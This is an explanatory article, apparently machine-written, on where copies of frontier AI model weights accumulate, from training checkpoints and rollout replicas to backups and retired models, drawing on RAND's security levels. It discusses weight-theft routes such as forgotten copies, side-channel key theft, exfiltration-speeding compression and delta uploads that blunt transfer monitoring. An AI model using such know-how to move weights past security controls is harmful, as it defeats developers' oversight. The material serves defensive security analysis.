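# Where copies of frontier AI model weights are kept, from training to retirement

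## What counts as a copy of a model's weights, and why does it matter where copies are?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as a set of files containing numbers. These numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters, and each one sets how strongly one part of the model's network affects another. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* compares them to dials. During training, a developer's computers process a vast body of text and other data and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights until the model's predictions are good. After that, the weights stay fixed. During inference, the process of producing an answer, a computer loads the weights along with code that specifies the order of the calculations (the model's architecture), then runs the user's text, converted to numbers, through those calculations.

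Anyone with the weights, that code and enough chips can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compares what it takes to build a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time) with what it takes to run a stolen one. Building one takes large amounts of chips, data and research; reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights skips all of that. The thief still needs hardware for inference, which RAND priced at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the architecture, which a skilled person might infer from the structure of the weights. These prices are old, but the gap between building a model and running a stolen one does not depend on them. Once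 a developer has published weights for anyone to download, guarding particular copies of them no longer achieves anything.

### Holding the weights and using the model

Most users of a frontier model never hold its weights. They send text through a website or an application programming interface (API) to servers that the developer controls, and get text back. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* includes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said its policy was not to distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and to give third parties an API so that the weights stayed under control.

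A developer that hosts a model controls it by monitoring its use, limiting the rate of requests, cutting off abusers, updating the safeguards and, if necessary, withdrawing the model (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Once somebody else has the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy, though it keeps them over its own servers. The safeguards inside the model are also weak protection against someone who can edit the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had released openly, for less than $200 of computing. A thief would have the same editing access to a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats stolen weights as carrying much the same risks as openly released ones, potentially with none of the mitigations, because a thief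 faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that a company does.

Every answer from an API also carries some information about the weights that produced it. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, through ordinary API access. The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model that way, with opinions running from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A cheaper method is distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. In September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). A distilled model may behave much like the original, but it has its own weights, so it is not a copy.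 Distillation doesn't move any of the developer's files, so keeping fewer copies would not prevent it.

### How large a copy is

The storage that a set of weights needs follows from two quantities:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The weights of a hypothetical model with two trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 2,000,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 4,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 4 terabytes (dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes). At 8 bits they take up 2 terabytes, and at 4 bits, 1 terabyte. Storing each number with fewer bits, called quantisation, rounds the weights, usually with little loss of capability. Quantised files are slightly larger than this calculation gives because they also hold some scaling factors. The example is of a plausible order of magnitude, since RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes.

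A four-terabyte model fits on one ordinary disk drive, which a person could carry out of a building in a pocket. Its size makes it harder to steal over a network and, according to RAND, makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression designed for the purpose can significantly reduce the time needed for exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of weights out of the systems where they belong. As a defence, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme to stretch the time covert exfiltration takes from minutes or hours to days or years.

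Weights also differ from a developer's other secrets in their size. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and a later RAND report observes that research insights are harder to protect than weights because they leak through conversations and visible screens. In a case from October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. A hidden microphone can pick up a discussion of research plans but cannot copy several terabytes of weights. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that no model weights, source code or customer data were taken. The engineer had entered no reported plea by mid-October, and nothing released shows what the device captured.

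### The forms a copy takes

For security purposes, a copy is any stored or loaded data from which someone could recover a working model. This includes much more than duplicates of one file, and a thief could do more with some forms than with others.

The simplest kind of copy is a complete, unencrypted file on a disk. A thief who had chips and the model's architecture could run the model from this file alone. Checkpoints, the snapshots that a developer saves during training, are also copies of this kind. They often include extra data for resuming training, which a thief could discard. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and it may date from before the developer added safeguards.

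A quantised copy is also usable alone, and for many purposes it is more convenient to steal than the original. In the example above, the 4-bit version is a quarter of the size of the 16-bit one and needs correspondingly less chip memory to run. An inventory that listed only the original 16-bit files would miss the 4-bit copy.

Frontier weights are too large for a single chip, so engineers split them into shards, each holding part of the numbers. They may split the stored files in the same way. All the shards together make one copy, however many machines they sit on. One shard out of eight will not run as a model, though RAND left open whether part of a model's weights would be of any use to an attacker. How well splitting protects the weights depends mostly on where the shards are. If they are all in one security domain (systems that one organisation runs under the same administrators and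 rules), an intruder who reaches one shard can probably reach the rest.

Encryption splits a copy in another way, into a file and a key. A well-encrypted file is unreadable without the key, but anyone who has both can recover the weights. An encrypted file therefore still counts as a copy, and its safety depends on where the key is. Many specialists think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through stray signals, such as a machine's radio emissions or power use, because so little data gets out that way. But a key is tiny, and RAND points out that an attacker could steal one through the same signals.

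The weights are also copied into the memory of the chips that run the model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how a serving system loads them when it starts and keeps them there, unchanged, for as long as the service runs. Encrypting the disk does not protect this copy, because the chip needs decrypted weights to compute. The main remedy available is confidential computing, in which hardware is meant to keep data encrypted in memory and shield it from the machine's own operator. On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, however, *CloakLM* reports that the hardware controls who may read the chip's main memory but leaves the contents unencrypted. It adds that most inference runs without even this protection, because it slows responses by about 10 to 20 per cent. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the best-defended sites,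 calls for data to stay encrypted until it is inside the chip. It also requires tamper protection, because the data is unencrypted there during computation. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most in AI security, and confidential computing came fourth.

A thief who extracted a full set of weights from chip memory would have a usable copy, although this is harder than copying a file. Each group of chips that holds a full set and answers requests independently is a replica, so each replica is another loaded copy.

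The adapter is the exception among these forms because it is useless without its base model. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further for a narrower job. They can do this by training a small set of additional weights, the adapter, and leaving the original ones unchanged. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that the base model keeps its usable accuracy without the adapter. Fine-tuning that changes all the weights produces a second full-size model that a thief could run. The same paper adds that a leaked model remains fully usable even if it has a watermark, a hidden mark that lets an owner prove where the model came from.

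### Where copies arise

RAND's report covers five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, public access through an API, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model. A full account of a model's life must also include storage after training, outside testing and retirement. The table lists the copies that could exist at each stage, but developers publish little about which ones actually do.

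| Stage | Copies that can exist | Who may run the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Checkpoints; weights in the training chips | Developer, or a cloud company for it |
| Storage after training | Final files, backups, quantised versions | Developer or cloud company |
| Research and fine-tuning | Working copies, fine-tuned models, adapters | Developer |
| Safety testing | Loaded weights, possibly files | Developer, possibly an outside tester |
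| Internal use and public service | Files at each site; a full set in every replica | Developer and cloud partners |
| Customer or government site | A full set on local machines | Customer, government or contractor |
| Retirement | Archives and leftovers | Anyone who held a copy earlier |

Jain and colleagues contrast training, when the weights change constantly and stay within a few tightly managed clusters, with public service, when finished weights sit for long periods on many machines, often in other companies' data centres. This is right about the weights in chip memory but less reassuring about saved checkpoints, which do not change once written and last until somebody deletes them.

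### The five security levels

RAND's report also supplied the scale on which most discussion of weight security now relies. It rates a system by the strongest attacker the system could probably stop:

- SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunists, whose attacks are untargeted or of moderate effort.
- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
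- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, of a kind that the top states can mount more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of the top-priority operations of those institutions.

The wording weakens from "likely" to "plausibly" at the last step for good reason. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the frontier developers at roughly SL3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious,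 stating that levels vary across the industry and that some developers have made no public commitment.

An overall rating like that hides differences in how well each copy is protected, because a security level applies to a system and a model can sit on many systems at once. If a developer keeps its main store at SL3 while a research team has a working copy on a server at SL1, an attacker who can beat SL1 can steal the model.

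### Neglected and forgotten copies

RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes "Additional (Less Secure) Copies of Sensitive Data", which it lists among the methods that bypass the main security system. Some of these copies are deliberate, such as a backup or a research team's local copy, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't invested in protecting them properly. Others are accidental, such as checkpoints left over from a training run or a duplicate that a researcher meant to keep for an afternoon, and they go unmonitored because everyone has forgotten them.

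RAND's examples come from outside AI. A laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held copies of personal records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. At the ride-hailing company Uber, attackers exploited backups of user databases that the company kept in a less secure environment, separate from its live systems. These cases show that large organisations do keep copies of sensitive data in poorly secured places. They show less about how often this happens with model weights, which are much larger than a table of names and addresses and so harder to leave on a laptop by mistake. Uber's case is the closer parallel, because terabyte-sized models are also backed up to secondary servers.

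RAND also argues that different kinds of attack can act as independent routes to the same weights, so strong defences on one route do not make up for weak defences on another. A developer whose defences are otherwise comprehensive can still have its model stolen through a spare copy. This is why RAND's rules on storing weights, which begin in earnest at SL2, call for consolidating copies on a limited number of monitored systems.

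Few losses of model weights are publicly documented. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible if leaks are distinguished from thefts, as they are in the 2026 report. Thefts may still have occurred without becoming public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never been made public. A thief who copies a forgotten checkpoint also leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice.

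## Where do copies build up while a model is being trained?

A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. During that time, copies of the unfinished model are held in the chips' memory, in the ordinary memory and disks of the machines that house them, and in shared storage. Late in training, developers also send the model to separate machines that generate answers for it to learn from. Closed developers publish little about this, so most public information comes from engineering papers by Meta, ByteDance, Nvidia and the developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

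### Copies in the training chips

The two-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 4 terabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model has to be split into shards. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the standard methods. Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer among several chips. Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different chips. Many recent models also contain sub-networks called "experts", only a few of which are used for each token, and engineers can place different experts on different chips. Each group of chips joined in these ways holds one full set of weights.

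Data parallelism then repeats the whole group. Each group trains on different text. At the end of every step (one round of adjustments to the weights), the groups pool their results and apply the same update, so their weights stay identical. The chips therefore hold as many copies as there are groups. Fully sharded data parallelism removes this duplication. Each chip keeps only its own slice of the weights and briefly fetches the rest when a calculation needs them. A run that shards across its whole cluster holds one copy, but its chips must exchange more data.

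Published layouts vary widely. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, uses Kimi K2 Thinking as a case study. This open-weight model of 1.1 trillion parameters, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was trained in groups of 256 chips. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta chose much larger groups, 10 to 20 of them with several thousand chips each. Each group holds one copy of the weights, sharded across its chips. Smaller groups would lose less capacity when a chip failed, but every group must hold the full training state. The same cluster would hold nearly 400 copies if it were divided into groups of 256.

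For a thief, the difference between 20 copies and 400 is smaller than it looks, because they usually sit in one security domain.

### What a checkpoint contains

The data a checkpoint stores for resuming training take up more space than the weights used to run the finished model. Most updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number, so the training software keeps a second set of weights at 32 bits, called the master weights, and applies the updates to those. The optimizer, the algorithm that sets the size of each update, also stores data for every weight. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients (the direction and strength of the change indicated by the training data) and one of their squares.

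| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | For two trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 4 terabytes |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 8 terabytes |
| Average of gradients | 4 | 8 terabytes |
| Average of squared gradients | 4 | 8 terabytes |
| Total | 14 | 28 terabytes |

Published checkpoint sizes are consistent with this total. Kartik and Tartow, who both worked for the storage vendor VAST Data, give 13.8 terabytes for a trillion parameters in *A Checkpoint on Checkpoints in LLMs* (2024), which drew on a paper by Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft researchers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model at about 840 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per parameter, because it leaves out the 16-bit weights. The total also depends on the optimizer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training an open-weight model with Muon, which normally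 keeps one running average instead of two and so needs about 10 bytes per parameter.

A thief would want the 16-bit weights, which make up only a seventh of the checkpoint, but could also take the master weights and round them to get the same set. The checkpoint's size slows down anyone who tries to copy all of it, but a developer who strips the optimizer records from old checkpoints to save space leaves behind everything a thief needs.

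### How many checkpoints accumulate on disk

Training runs save checkpoints because hardware fails. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a run on 100,000 chips. Their system writes a checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes at about 20 seconds a step. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-chip run, reports a save about every 2 hours 13 minutes during stable training, though the interval changed with the training configuration. Kartik and Tartow cite an Nvidia recommendation to save every four hours.

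The table applies these intervals to a hypothetical 60-day run of the two-trillion-parameter model, on the assumption that nobody deletes anything.

| Interval | Checkpoints after 60 days | Storage at 28 terabytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 33 minutes (Meta) | about 2,600 | about 73 petabytes |
| 2 hours 13 minutes (504-chip run) | about 650 | about 18 petabytes |
| 4 hours (Nvidia's advice) | 360 | about 10 petabytes |

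Few developers would pay to keep 73 petabytes of nearly identical files, so the number of copies depends more on the retention rule than on the save interval. If the system keeps only the three latest checkpoints, there are three on disk however often it saves. If it also keeps one per day, there are 63 by the end of the run, taking up about 1.8 petabytes.

Teams have good reasons to keep some older checkpoints. Kartik and Tartow mention going back to change a setting partway through, and rerunning part of the training to reproduce a result. Older checkpoints can also help a team recover from numerical faults. In a Meta run on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from such faults to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of two trillion parameters suddenly jumped to enormous values. Checkpoints saved after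 such a fault may contain the damage, so a team that kept only the last two hours' worth might have no undamaged checkpoint to return to. Debugging also produces more copies. To find the faulty machine, Meta's engineers rerun stretches of training under conditions that should give identical results and compare the checkpoints.

Developers rarely publish their rules for retaining checkpoints. A frontier developer could plausibly have a handful of checkpoints from a current run or several hundred, and outsiders cannot tell which.

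### From chip memory to remote storage

Checkpointing has two stages, which *Checkmate* (2025) calls copy and persist. The system first copies the training state out of chip memory, typically into host memory (the ordinary memory of the machine that houses the chips), and then writes that copy to more durable storage. If training waits for both stages, it stops for 30 to 60 seconds on a 70-billion-parameter model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. If the write happens in the background, the pause falls to under a second, and host memory holds an extra copy until the write finishes.

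Sometimes the software makes that copy by accident. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on a Qwen model, found that its checkpoint writer was duplicating every parameter shard and optimizer record before saving, about 940 gibibytes (1,010 gigabytes) on each machine. The engineers removed the duplication because it wasted memory.

Some systems save checkpoints to memory first, rather than to disk. One called Gemini, unrelated to Google's model, stores them in the memory of other machines in the cluster, so that a machine that fails can recover its state from a neighbour. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines several tiers of storage. It uses local and neighbouring memory for small files that record only recent changes, and moves the full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. The whole process took under 10 seconds on models of up to 40 billion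 parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

Copies next build up on local disks. *FlashNext-RL* saves its full training checkpoint to drives inside the training machine in about 70 seconds, and its engineers accept that they lose the checkpoint if the machine is replaced. The same step also exports a smaller, 360-gigabyte file that contains only the weights, in the standard format that inference software loads. Each save therefore leaves two usable copies.

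A drive inside a training machine can also leave the building when the machine breaks. During Meta's 32,000-chip run, a firmware bug locked solid-state drives in read-only mode. If such a drive held part of a checkpoint, technicians could not wipe it by overwriting it, as they usually would.

Checkpoints are copied last to shared or remote storage, where they survive the loss of the whole cluster. Only one data-parallel group has to write each checkpoint, since the others hold the same weights, so adding groups does not add checkpoints. In the trillion-parameter example that Kartik and Tartow describe, one group of 512 chips, out of 3,072 in total, wrote the 13.8-terabyte checkpoint in about 50 seconds, but on a restart each of the six groups has to read a full copy back.

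Meta avoids most of those restarts by keeping the other groups running when one fails. Healthy chips write the current training state to their host machines' ordinary memory, and the recovering group fetches it from there. With a failure every 18 minutes, this could happen about 80 times a day. Each time, a full training state passes through that memory without appearing in a list of saved checkpoints.

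### Reinforcement learning adds working replicas

After the main phase of training, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, coding and use of tools. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollout, is ordinary inference and takes over 70 per cent of the total time, according to *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Many developers therefore run rollout on separate machines, and the trainer has to send those machines the new weights after each update.

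More copies also fit on the same hardware during rollout. Storing the full training state of the two-trillion-parameter model takes at least 350 H100 chips (28 terabytes divided by 80 gigabytes per chip), while the 16-bit weights alone fit on 50. A thousand chips could therefore hold two full training states or up to 20 rollout replicas, though somewhat fewer replicas would fit because each also needs working memory.

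Three published systems give enough detail to count the copies of a model with about a trillion parameters, based on the number of chips each system uses per copy.

| System | Training side | Rollout side |
|---|---|---|
| *fabric-lib* (2025) | 256 chips, 1 copy | 128 chips, 4 copies |
| Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge* | 256 chips, 1 copy | 256 chips, 8 copies |
| Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorHub* | 768 chips, 48 copies | 256 chips, 16 copies |

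*fabric-lib*, from the AI search company Perplexity, transfers the weights of Kimi K2 in about 1.2 seconds. It converts them from 16 bits to 8 during the transfer, so quantised copies exist well before the model is finished. The third row describes a stress test of ByteDance's production software. For this test, engineers built a mock trillion-parameter model by repeating the layers of a smaller one. The row's copy count is high because the training chips take turns at rollout and hold the weights in the same compact arrangement of 16 chips per copy. With a real model of 260 billion parameters, the same software served ten copies.

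Moonshot's *Checkpoint-engine* serves a larger fleet, updating Kimi K2 across "thousands of GPUs" in about 20 seconds. If each copy took 32 chips, as in the first two rows of the table, even 2,000 chips would hold about 60 copies. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the trainer and the rollout fleet run on separate chips and every replica receives each update.

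Engineers in this field are trying to save time, which can increase or reduce the number of copies. In one production workload at Meta, chips sat idle for up to 27 per cent of the run waiting for weights. An internal Meta framework moved the weights into host memory, then every rollout machine assembled the full model in its own host memory before loading the parts it needed. *WeightBridge* avoids those intermediate copies by sending each part directly from chip to chip. An optional mode brings some of them back by staging the weights in host memory on both sides, so that training and rollout can continue during the transfer.

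ByteDance's system mostly avoids extra copies. A central server keeps a list of which machines hold which version of the weights, and a machine that needs a version reads it directly from one that has it. The system does put a copy in host memory when a version that is still needed might otherwise be lost, and it can also do so to speed up transfers between data centres. Some of the machines are spot instances, which are spare capacity that the cluster can reclaim without warning. Copies on these machines come and go, so an inventory could be out of date within hours. The central server's list stays current because the transfers depend on it, which makes it a promising starting point for counting copies.

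### Sending weights between regions and companies

Until recently, the size of the weights kept rollout machines close to the trainer. Jiang and colleagues at Nvidia calculate that a full trillion-parameter checkpoint takes 87.5 minutes to travel between two Amazon cloud regions, which is too long to repeat after every update. But *NeMo-DCR* found that only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of the stored values changed in a step in six open-weight models.

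Rounding explains why. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) goes through the arithmetic for bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format. It has 128 representable values between one power of two and the next, so a weight *w* changes in storage only if the update exceeds roughly:

|*w*| ÷ 256

A typical weight is about 0.019, and at that size a 16-bit value registers a change only if it is larger than about 0.00007. Reinforcement learning updates are around 0.000003, about 25 times too small. The 32-bit master weights still record them, and the 16-bit value changes once enough have accumulated.

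A trainer can therefore send only the values that changed, a file known as a delta, and the receiver can rebuild the new weights exactly. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) does this by overwriting the changed values, so the result matches the trainer's 16-bit weights bit for bit. The savings are large:

- Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports an average delta of 20.3 gibibytes for a checkpoint of 1,024.
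- THUDM's *Delta Weight Sync*, documentation for open-source training software, gives about 5 gigabytes for a model of 355 billion parameters and names training and rollout in different data centres as the main use.
- Baseten, a model-hosting company, compressed 717 gibibytes of comparison data for the model GLM-5.3 to 1.55.
- *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) cut transfers 79-fold for an 8-billion-parameter model and ran training across up to four regions, using chips rented from several clouds.

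The first and third figures come from vendors describing their own products, but the independent measurements point the same way.

The clearest production case is Composer 2, a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the software company Cursor. Before Cursor had finished training it, another company had copies of its weights on machines in the United States and Europe. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor hired that company, Fireworks AI, to run the rollouts. After every step, the trainer uploaded compressed changes to a shared storage bucket in Amazon's cloud. Each of Fireworks AI's clusters downloaded the changes and rebuilt the full model, with no direct connection to the training cluster.

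Deltas reduce traffic but tend to add copies, because the sender has to keep the previous version to work out what changed. In Nvidia's design, the training machines keep this baseline in host memory, and it is about 3 to 4 per cent larger than the model itself. Hugging Face's version needs a snapshot on both the sender and the receiver. Storage buckets also need an occasional full checkpoint so that new rollout clusters have a starting point. Hugging Face's default is one in every ten updates. Fireworks AI reports that deltas reduced its transfers by about 94 per cent over 50 steps, which works out at two full copies and 48 deltas. At that rate, a run of a thousand steps would leave 40 full copies in the bucket unless somebody deleted the old ones.

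A single delta is useless without the version it modifies, but an intruder who had one full checkpoint could keep it up to date by collecting the later deltas, each about a fiftieth of the size. Deltas also make theft harder to spot. If weights never leave the training cluster, a security team can treat a large outbound transfer as a sign of possible theft. Such a transfer is much weaker evidence when the trainer uploads weights to outside storage every few minutes.

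### Training at several sites

Training a model across several sites also spreads full copies of its weights, because the work is easiest to divide by data-parallel group, and each group holds a full copy. Chips within a group exchange data constantly and need short connections, while groups only need to combine their results once per step. Meta's 100,000-chip cluster filled several neighbouring data-centre buildings, and its engineers kept each group within one building and spread the groups across buildings. Every building with a complete group therefore held at least one full set of weights.

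Closed developers also train at more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres, and notes that the distances between them are not public. *FoMoE* (2026) adds Gemini 2.5. Each site probably had a full copy, because long-distance traffic is expensive. Multi-site training does not prove this, since engineers could in principle put successive layers of one copy at different sites.

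Over longer distances, sites can train separately for many steps and combine their results only occasionally. Such methods, including DiLoCo, keep a full replica at every site. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) trained a single tiny model (0.6 billion parameters) across three public supercomputers: LUMI in Finland, Frontier in the United States and Snellius in the Netherlands. Any site that joined the run received the current model. The three machines belong to different organisations, so copies crossed security domains as well as borders.

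To save bandwidth and memory, *FoMoE* instead divides the experts in each layer among the sites, so that no site has to hold them all. This could also limit a thief who broke into one site to only part of the model, as long as the sites had different administrators and no site stored the assembled checkpoint.

### How much carries over to closed developers

Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and the Qwen models in these experiments are open-weight, and Cursor built Composer 2 on the open weights of Kimi K2.5. Their developers have less to lose from a stolen checkpoint. Moonshot was going to publish Kimi K2 anyway, and a thief who took Composer 2 would gain only what Cursor had added to a model that was already free. These developers can accept shared buckets and rented machines that OpenAI or Anthropic might refuse. Meta's and ByteDance's papers are better evidence of how closed models are developed, because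 they describe what large companies do on their own clusters.

Any developer that trains a two-trillion-parameter model with Adam at the usual precision has to hold about 28 terabytes of training state, save it often enough to recover from hardware failures, and send fresh weights to the machines that run rollouts. Closed developers therefore almost certainly have checkpoints, host-memory copies and rollout replicas in some form. But they choose which copies to keep and for how long, how many machines to use for rollouts, and whether to use outside companies to run them. The practices of open-weight developers are weak evidence about those choices.

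## What copies remain after training ends and after a model is retired?

When a training run ends, the developer picks a final version of the model and reassigns the chips to other work. The weights in the chips' memory disappear when they are overwritten or the power goes off. Files on disk last until somebody deletes them, and several groups inside a company have reasons to keep them. Developers have made promises about retired models, but outsiders have to infer most of what else developers keep from how the engineering works.

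### Files left over from development

The hypothetical 60-day run that kept one checkpoint a day ended with 63 checkpoints, taking up about 1.8 petabytes. Removing the data needed to resume training would shrink them to about 250 terabytes (63 × 4 terabytes), small enough that a developer can easily afford to keep them all.

Of all the checkpoints, developers are most likely to keep the base model, the version saved after the main phase of training and before most of the safety training. They can build several products from it and return to it if a later stage goes wrong. They may also keep versions that follow instructions without refusing, which are useful for testing how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed. A thief who took either version would have fewer safeguards to remove, or none.

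Fine-tuning adds more files. If a team tries twenty variants of the two-trillion-parameter model and retrains all the weights each time, it produces another 80 terabytes of weights. Serving the model on different makers' chips can add more, because each type may need its own number format and way of splitting the weights. Engineers can store the converted files to avoid repeating the conversion. Storing the 16-bit original with an 8-bit and a 4-bit version takes 7 terabytes and leaves three usable copies, possibly under a single model name.

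Researchers' working copies are the hardest to track. At SL2, RAND accepts that a company may have several untracked copies on its network, for example because researchers copied the weights to a separate server. The company must still protect those copies to the same standard, and it must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. At SL3, the company must keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and employees cannot freely make more copies.

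RAND also suggests that research could continue under the stricter rule if researchers used the model through two restricted interfaces. One would run an input through the model and return the final layer's output, and the other would run the calculation backwards to produce the gradients needed for fine-tuning. Researchers could then fine-tune a model without being able to read its weights.

### How cloud storage multiplies or splits a file

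Cloud object storage suits large files such as model weights. It lets users access each file as a single named object without managing the drives that hold it. Drives fail often and whole buildings occasionally do, so the service stores extra data that lets it recover the file.

With replication, the storage service writes the whole file in several places. If it replicates a 4-terabyte model across three buildings, there are three complete copies taking up 12 terabytes, although the developer's file listing shows only one.

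Erasure coding splits the file and adds extra pieces from which the service can rebuild a missing one. In the simplest version, the service cuts the file into two halves, A and B, and computes a third piece, P, that records for each pair of bits whether they differ:

P = A ⊕ B

A storage service can split a 4-terabyte model file into two halves, A and B, and compute a third piece, P, in which each bit is 1 if the matching bits in A and B differ and 0 if they are the same. Each piece is kept in a different building. If the building with A burns down, the service can recover A by comparing B and P in the same way. Each piece is 2 terabytes, so the total is 6 terabytes, compared with 12 for three full copies, and no building holds the complete model. Larger systems use more pieces. If a code can rebuild the file from any *k* of its *n* pieces, the pieces together take up *n* ÷ *k* times the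 size of the file.

Providers can also combine the methods, for instance by keeping a full set of coded pieces in each of two regions. One file in a listing may therefore be stored as several physical copies, or as a single copy that is not complete at any one site. The difference matters if a thief carries drives out of a building, but not if an intruder has a stolen login, because the service assembles the file on request.

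Neither method replaces a backup. If an engineer deletes the file by mistake or an attacker corrupts it, the service applies the change everywhere. To survive this, a backup has to be separate from the main store, preferably at another site and under other administrators, so that one compromised account cannot destroy both. A second security domain then also holds a full set of weights.

### Backing up weights while keeping few copies

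The full list of controls that RAND issued with its guide to securing AI systems includes regularly backing up model weights and storing the backups in secure locations. RAND's 2024 report, however, treats additional copies as a way for thieves to get in. The list gives two reasons for backups, which are that they help prevent theft and that they allow recovery after a compromise. Only the second is convincing, because a spare copy protects a developer against loss and tampering but does not make the original harder to steal. The shorter page on deployment in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has six controls for weights, and backup is not among them.

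The two pieces of advice are compatible if the backup is one of the few central locations that SL3 allows and has the same protection as the rest. A simple calculation suggests keeping only a few copies. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of losing its copy in a given year, and the sites fail independently. The chance of losing all *n* copies that year is then 0.01ⁿ, which is one in 100 for a single copy, one in 10,000 for two and one in a million for three. A fourth copy would add almost no protection against loss, but it would add another place from which the model could be stolen.

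Backing up "regularly" is also poor advice for a finished model. A customer database needs fresh backups because it changes every day, but final weights never change, so weekly backups would only add identical copies. A developer can back up the weights once and then check at intervals that the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, still matches the original. RAND also recommends such checks in its list.

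If all the copies depend on one encryption key, losing that key means losing every copy, however many buildings they are in. At SL5, RAND calls for keys to be irrecoverable, with no alternative way to get in. This would rule out the "break glass" access that RAND's interviewees described, in which a few people, for example in operations or the legal department, can reach every key in an emergency. RAND was particularly concerned about such access because it bypasses many other defences.

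### What developers keep after retiring a model

A developer can retire a model by no longer offering it, without having to delete its weights. Storing weights is cheap, but serving them occupies chips. Anthropic explained in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number on offer.

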